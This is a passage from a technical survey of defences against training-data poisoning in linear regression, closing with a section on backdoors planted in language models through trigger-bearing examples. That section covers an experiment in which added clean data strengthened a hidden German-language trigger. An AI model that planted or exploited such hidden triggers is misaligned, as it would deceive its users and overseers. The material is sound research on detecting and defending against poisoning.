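This guarantee is much weaker because it covers only "some subset" of the points. Suppose there are nine clean points at x = 0 and one at x = 1, all with label 0, and a poisoned point at x = 1 with label 100. Discarding either point at x = 1 leaves a perfect fit, so the global minimum may discard the clean one and have a slope of 100. The guarantee still holds, because the nine points at x = 0 fit perfectly.

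TRIM did well in practice against the attacks of its time. Jagielski and colleagues poisoned between 4% and 20% of the points in medical, loan and house-price data sets. Their strongest attack raised the mean squared error by a factor of up to 156. With TRIM, the error was within 1% of the unpoisoned model's in most experiments.

*Robust Linear Regression Against Training Data Poisoning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the clean inputs lie close to a low-dimensional subspace and that the analyst knows a lower bound on the number of clean rows. Its method finds the subspace, then runs a trimmed regression inside it.

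They work out exactly when the first step is possible. If the inputs contain no noise, the attacker needs as many rows to prevent it as there are clean rows outside the largest group that fits into a smaller subspace. For example, if only 30 films are documentaries and the other films don't vary along that feature, 30 invented rows are enough to defeat any method at least half the time. If the attacker has fewer rows, an exhaustive search finds the subspace, and if the labels are also free of noise, the attacker can't change the fit at all.

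The guarantee is loose when the labels are noisy. With one poisoned row for every four clean ones, it bounds the mean squared difference from the true predictions by about 19σ² times a logarithmic factor. The exact algorithms also take exponential time, so Liu and colleagues use faster approximations in practice.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found earlier defences inadequate against poisoning made to be inconspicuous. Their own defence, BayesClean, fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives every prediction a standard deviation. This has two parts, the estimated noise and the uncertainty of the line at that input. BayesClean rejects points whose labels are too many standard deviations from the prediction. (The printed rule compares the size of the label with the size of the upper limit, instead of measuring the label's distance from the prediction. Taken literally, it would never reject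 a label of 0.)

BayesClean needs neither a trusted pool nor the number of poisoned rows, and its cutoffs stay the same across data sets. In the experiments it beat most other defences when more than 20–30% of the data were poisoned, but it was only competitive at low shares. There is no theorem for BayesClean, and the experiments measured prediction error, not how many of the rejected points were really poisoned.

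Accounting for predictive uncertainty also makes the method less likely to flag high-leverage points. In the ten-point example with a = 10 and an error of 11, all the residuals have size 1. Predictions are much less certain at x = 10 than at x = 1, so the corrupted point looks the least unusual, at about 0.7 standard deviations from its prediction compared with about 0.95 for each clean point.

| Method | Assumes | Guarantees |
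|---|---|---|
| Sparse outlier regression | α below 1, errors above the floor | the flagged set equals T |
| Filtering, then Huber | known covariance of the clean inputs, a limit on the corrupted share | β close to the best possible accuracy |
| TRIM | known number of poisoned rows | low error on most clean rows, at the global minimum |
| Low-rank method | inputs near a recoverable subspace, a lower bound on the clean rows | bounded prediction error |
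| BayesClean | fixed cutoffs | nothing formal |

Only sparse outlier regression is guaranteed, under its assumptions, to identify exactly which points are corrupted, but an attacker who controls the inputs can break those assumptions more easily than the other methods' assumptions. DUTI and the verification game avoid some of these problems, but they need labels that someone has checked.

### Measuring how vulnerable a data set is

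An analyst could ask how large an attack would have to be, instead of looking for one. This is hard to compute even when the attacker can change only labels. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) considers a two-class classifier and one test point that the attacker wants to move to the other class. It defines robustness as the smallest number of training labels the attacker must change so that some linear classifier fits all the resulting labels and puts the test point in the desired class. Deciding whether this number is below a given limit is NP-complete, so no algorithm solves every case efficiently unless P = NP.

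The proof turns a known hard problem into a data set. In a network of points joined by lines, the task is to find the fewest points that touch every line. Each point becomes a negative training example and each line a positive one, and changing a label corresponds to choosing a point. (The printed proof works only for classifiers without a constant term. With one, weights of 2 and a constant of −3 achieve the attacker's goal without changing any label. Adding enough positive examples at the origin repairs it.)

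Gupta and colleagues therefore compute upper and lower bounds, which can be far apart. For a census data set with 80,136 training points, the upper bound averaged 2,542 label changes and the lower bound averaged 87. In a set of handwritten digits, changing two of 1,404 labels was enough for some classifier to classify a particular 0 as a 4. But the victim's training procedure may not produce that classifier. On the digit data, the changes that the tool found produced the desired error only 17% of the time.

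Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, ask how many observations one would have to remove to reverse a regression's conclusion. Their audit assumes no corruption. One example is a study of whether democracies publish more accurate growth figures than dictatorships. Earlier algorithms had found a set of 2.8% of the observations whose removal reverses the result, but couldn't rule out a much smaller set. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that removing 0.7% or less can't reverse it.

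An influential observation may be correct, so the 2.8% are not necessarily poisoned. The 0.7% certificate does protect one conclusion of the study against limited poisoning. If an attacker had inserted up to 0.7% of the rows, with any inputs and labels, the certificate would cover their removal, so the conclusion would have had the same sign without them. The certificate does not identify which rows are false.

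### Poisoned examples in language models

Many attacks on language models plant a backdoor that changes the model's behavior when a prompt contains a particular trigger. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (Granziol and Flynn, 2025) models such an attack in linear regression by adding a fixed pattern to some inputs and changing their labels. The regression then gives the pattern a large weight. If the pattern has size s and appears in a share θ of the rows, it moves the prediction for a new input a fraction s²θ/(1 + s²θ) of the way to the attacker's label. (The printed formula has an extra factor of 2, which would let the prediction overshoot that label.) A strong trigger can therefore make up for a small share of poisoned rows, as high leverage does.

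A trigger that never occurs in clean data also defeats sparse outlier regression completely. Suppose the trigger is one of the features. It is zero at every clean point, so a linear function of the inputs can equal the label errors at the poisoned points and zero at the clean ones. The regression therefore fits every poisoned label perfectly and flags none of them. The eigenvalue condition excludes this case, as it does the case of the documentaries that only the hired users had rated.

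Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. They told a language model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, all for prompts from a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. When they added to the training data 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the trained model answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

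They explain this with a ridge regression, which penalises the squared coefficients. It has one feature for the task and one for the trigger. In the poisoned examples the two always occur together, and the penalty favours the task because that feature is larger. Clean examples contain the task without the unwanted behaviour, so the regression has to attribute the behaviour to the trigger. The share of the behaviour that the trigger then evokes is

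1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, q measures how similar their tasks are, and a and c come from the penalty. With the constants that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration (a = 50, c = 1,500) and q = 1, adding the 100,000 clean lists raises the share from 3% to 76%.

As in the linear theory, the effect of a training example depends on the other examples. In that theory, α depends on the clean inputs as much as on the corrupted ones, and checking points one at a time misses groups that mask each other. The 5,000 poisoned lists would likewise have seemed harmless if tested on their own.

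But much of the theory does not carry over. In regression, copying the clean points lowers α and makes the corrupted points easier to find. In the German experiment, clean examples of the same task made the poison more effective. The theory also limits the share of corrupted points, while about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones were enough to create the backdoor. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier finding that about 250 poisoned documents can create a backdoor in models of very different sizes, regardless of how much clean data there is.

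Most importantly, the mean-shift model requires a true label from which the recorded label deviates by some amount γ_i. The poisoned lists contained only numbers in the requested format, and any continuation of a list was acceptable, so there was no error γ_i to estimate.

An image classifier in the same paper is closer to the regression setting because its poisoned labels were plainly wrong. The researchers put a white patch on pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them 7. When they added correctly labelled pictures of those digits without the patch, the share of other patched digits that the network classified as 7 rose from 10% to 61%. Sparse outlier regression might find the wrong labels if it used features that don't encode the patch, but the labels would again fit if it used features the network had learned that do.
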